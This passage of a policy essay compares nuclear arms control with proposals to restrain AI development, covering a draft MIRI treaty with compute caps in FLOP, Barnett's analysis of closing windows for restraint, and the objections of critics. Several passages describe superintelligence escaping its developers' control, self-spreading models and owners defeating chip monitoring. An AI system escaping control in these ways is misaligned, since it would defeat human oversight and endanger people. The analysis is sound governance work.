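| Governing a technology in its first years | The discovery of fission, the wartime bomb project, the Baruch Plan | Secrets leak, and a crisis can briefly make radical plans respectable |
| Avoiding disaster between rival states | Deterrence, the arms race, the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Threats against a rival's AI projects, and control of computer chips in place of uranium |
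| Creating international bodies and treaties | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, and treaties on missiles, warheads, and chemical and biological weapons | Methods of inspection, and warnings about their limits |
| Making AI safe at home | Regulation of nuclear power | Proof of safety in advance, accident reports, rules on who pays for damage |

Hatz's examples of arms control treaties do not include a test ban. This is surprising because a limit on developing new AI systems would leave existing ones in use, much as the test bans let states keep their bombs.

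Critics often object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. Hatz answers that a comparison can still be useful because it supplies theories such as deterrence, shows which methods would fail for AI, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. The warnings about failure are the most solid of these benefits. The support for bold proposals is easier to misuse, since the boldest nuclear proposal, the Baruch Plan, was never adopted.

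Hatz also noticed that earlier studies often concerned the 1940s, when scientists were trying to control a bomb that did not exist or had only just appeared, whereas recent ones more often concern the treaties and agencies of later decades. Hatz links this shift to the speed of AI development, and warns that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

### The argument for acting early

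Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, the AI safety organisation that published the study of Szilard, make a detailed case for early restraint in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They think developers do not know how to make such a system share human goals, and that it could well cause human extinction.

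In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks the narrower question of whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they one day decide they must. This question matters even to people who doubt the forecast.

The answer depends largely on the difference between training a model and running it. In training, a developer feeds a program huge amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until it performs well. This can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. To stop anyone from training a dangerous model, a government can watch a limited number of large data centres, but once the model exists, the government has to watch every small group of chips that could run it.

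The developer also could not prove to a rival government that it had undone the training by deleting every copy of the model's weights. The weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and developers routinely make many copies during training. Arms control inspectors have had an easier job with missiles, which they can count and watch workers destroy.

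Barnett lists 15 developments that could take the option of restraint away, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Too many existing chips in unknown places; too many chip factories to track | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
| Cheaper training | More efficient methods; new approaches, including running models for longer | Training across many small sites; failed limits on research | |
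| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can spread by itself | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; changes in world politics | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

More efficient training is the easiest of these to quantify. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, developers could train an equally capable model with a hundredth of the computation after a little over four years, and at the faster rate after little more than one. If the trend continued until a single consumer graphics card was enough, governments could no longer control AI by controlling computation.

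Delay made the test bans easier to monitor, but Barnett expects it to make AI harder to monitor because chips will become more widespread and more powerful.

Nobody can say when it will be too late. Developers do not know what a model will be able to do until they train it, so governments might pass that point without noticing. Barnett therefore recommends that governments preserve the option by tracking existing chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, funding research on monitoring, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting to exchange information with rivals.

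Like Henry Smyth in 1949, Barnett prefers the choice that is easier to reverse. Smyth's critics could object that the Soviet Union would use the delay to get ahead, but that objection applies less to Barnett, who is not yet asking anyone to stop.

### A limit on computation

Scher and colleagues have drafted the treaty that Barnett has in mind. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people went on using existing AI. The United States and China would run it together, and each could veto its decisions.

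The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training. It measures groups of chips against the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
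| Small-scale training | Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored group of chips could therefore run small experiments, but a banned training run would be impractically slow.

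The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the most advanced in 2025, took about three times that much computation to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. They call their numbers guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

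A cap on computation would soon lose its effect if training kept getting cheaper, so the draft treaty also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, place auditors in some organisations and protect informants. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

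Some writers on artificial intelligence cite the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 as a precedent for setting a numerical limit, and the 1963 treaty as a precedent for leaving out, at first, what governments cannot yet check. They also warn that a precedent shows only that governments can do something of the kind, not that it will work. Extending the comparison with the yield limit further than they do reveals some problems.

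The 1974 treaty limited yield directly, whereas a limit on computation would restrict only one ingredient of a capable model. A 150-kiloton explosion was as large in 1990 as in 1976. If training efficiency had tripled every year between those dates, a model trained at an unchanged limit in 1990 would have matched one that needed nearly five million times as much computation in 1976. More accurate missiles also weakened the yield limit somewhat, but far more slowly, and negotiators never had to ban weapons research to keep it meaningful.

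A treaty on AI would not need a "whoops" clause for accidental breaches, because developers can calculate in advance how many operations they will use, even though they cannot predict how dangerous the result will be.

AI training differs from nuclear testing most in how hard it is to detect. Seismometers in other countries can pick up a large underground explosion, but a training run produces no such signal. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100 chips from their size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Even at a known site, inspectors would need continuous access to check what the chips were doing.

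Some of those chips would belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. States often refuse inspections that might reveal a weakness, as Khrushchev did, so the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. But a rival would be most suspicious of those sites. Barnett points out that the superpowers accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, despite their deep distrust. But by then each had thousands of warheads to protect it if the other cheated.

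Better technology could make inspections less intrusive. Engineers might build chips that reliably show inspectors what the chips are being used for, but Scher and colleagues think this will probably take another two to five years. In this respect, waiting would make an agreement easier.

The draft assumes that existing models can safely be left running, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that these models could do much to advance AI research. By late 2026 that assumption was weaker, as AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading companies. A treaty signed now might have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

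### The objections

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and has far more uses than nuclear technology. They add that governments can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium from a bomb programme but have no equivalent control over AI. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. They also argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They would rather rely on standards and existing regulators, such as those for aviation and medicines.

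Horowitz and Kahn criticise attempts to control who has a technology. Some of their objections are weaker against a limit on development, which would let every country keep the AI it already uses. They also agree with Barnett about chips more than their conclusion suggests, since they too think the present concentration of chipmaking may not last. They conclude that controls can only buy time, while Barnett wants governments to use that time to prepare for restraint.

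The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is harder to answer. A training run that might produce a dangerous model might also produce a better tool for programmers and drug researchers. The test ban negotiators faced a similar problem with civil nuclear explosions, but no large industry depended on them.

AI already has a private industry. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Kennedy could win over the weapons laboratories by promising public money, since the government already funded them. A cap on AI training would also hurt private companies and their investors, as Scher and colleagues admit.

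Klyman and Piliero also observe that the advantages of AI do not level off, which may be the most serious obstacle. By 1996 the established nuclear powers expected little from further tests, but today's AI would be a poor substitute for a much more capable system. If major powers give up only what they can replace, they will reject a cap on training.

Scher and colleagues can answer that a system likely to kill everyone is worth nothing to the country that builds it. The answer is sound if leaders believe in the danger. Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence "ambiguous and unproven", although they accept that it might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make AI more like the bomb. Much of the argument about the nuclear analogy is about whether superintelligence is possible and how dangerous it would be.

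Klyman and Piliero would mostly limit how states use AI rather than how they develop it. They cite a Cold War agreement that required American and Soviet ships to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other. It restricted what the navies did, so it did not become obsolete when their ships changed. For AI, they suggest that the United States and China promise to limit its use in influence operations and notify each other of large training runs. Governments could agree to such rules more easily than to a cap on development, but the rules would not stop anyone from building a system that its developers could not control.

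Another common objection is that AI has not yet caused a disaster. Klyman and Piliero write that nuclear controls were a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, finds this account of nuclear history too simple in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Governments took more than a decade after the war to create the agency, and several leading figures of the period thought they could not stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Eisenhower proposed the agency partly to make nuclear technology look legitimate and to draw attention away from its military side.

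The failure of the 1946 talks supports Röhrlich's argument. Even if an AI disaster did push governments to act, they might agree only to a narrow ban, as they did in response to fallout in 1963. After a devastating cyberattack, for example, they might ban AI systems built for hacking but still allow large training runs.

### Whether restraint on AI would be early or late

Today's AI systems are an established technology. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in 2022, gained 100 million users within months, and companies and armed forces now rely on systems like it. Withdrawing these systems would be late restraint, which Scher and colleagues do not propose.

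Autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control, are close to the line between emerging and established technology. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), campaigners say that armed drones have already attacked targets independently in a few conflicts, but armies have not deployed autonomous weapons widely.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for these weapons, after more than a decade of talks. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations, and most governments at the meeting supported a binding agreement. But the talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them could block a text.

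*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal became weaker during the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for binding rules, but ABC News also reports that the final text was weaker than most countries wanted. Governments have until 2028 to produce a text and have not decided whether it will be binding.

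Governments adopted the ban on blinding lasers under the same convention, so the consensus rule cannot fully explain the weaker result. Russia and the United States want freedom to develop autonomous weapons, which probably matter more to them than blinding lasers did. A limit on autonomy would also be hard to verify, because two drones can look identical even if only one needs a person's permission to fire.

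Scher and colleagues cite the laser ban as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it appears. It is a weak precedent for superintelligence, which governments may think far more valuable than the banned lasers. The ban also does not try to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

A ban on superintelligence would be early restraint, since no such system exists, but the companies, chips and methods that might produce one are already established. Vannevar Bush's 1952 proposal is a closer parallel than the treaties of 1963 and 1974, because it would have let both superpowers keep their atomic bombs but stopped them just short of the hydrogen bomb.

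The parallel is discouraging, because Bush's idea never reached Moscow, even though a forbidden test would have been much easier to detect than a forbidden training run. But nobody in 1952 expected a hydrogen bomb to escape its owner's control and destroy the country that had built it. If leaders came to expect this of superintelligence, they would have a reason to hold back that their predecessors lacked, though they would still want proof that their rivals were doing the same.
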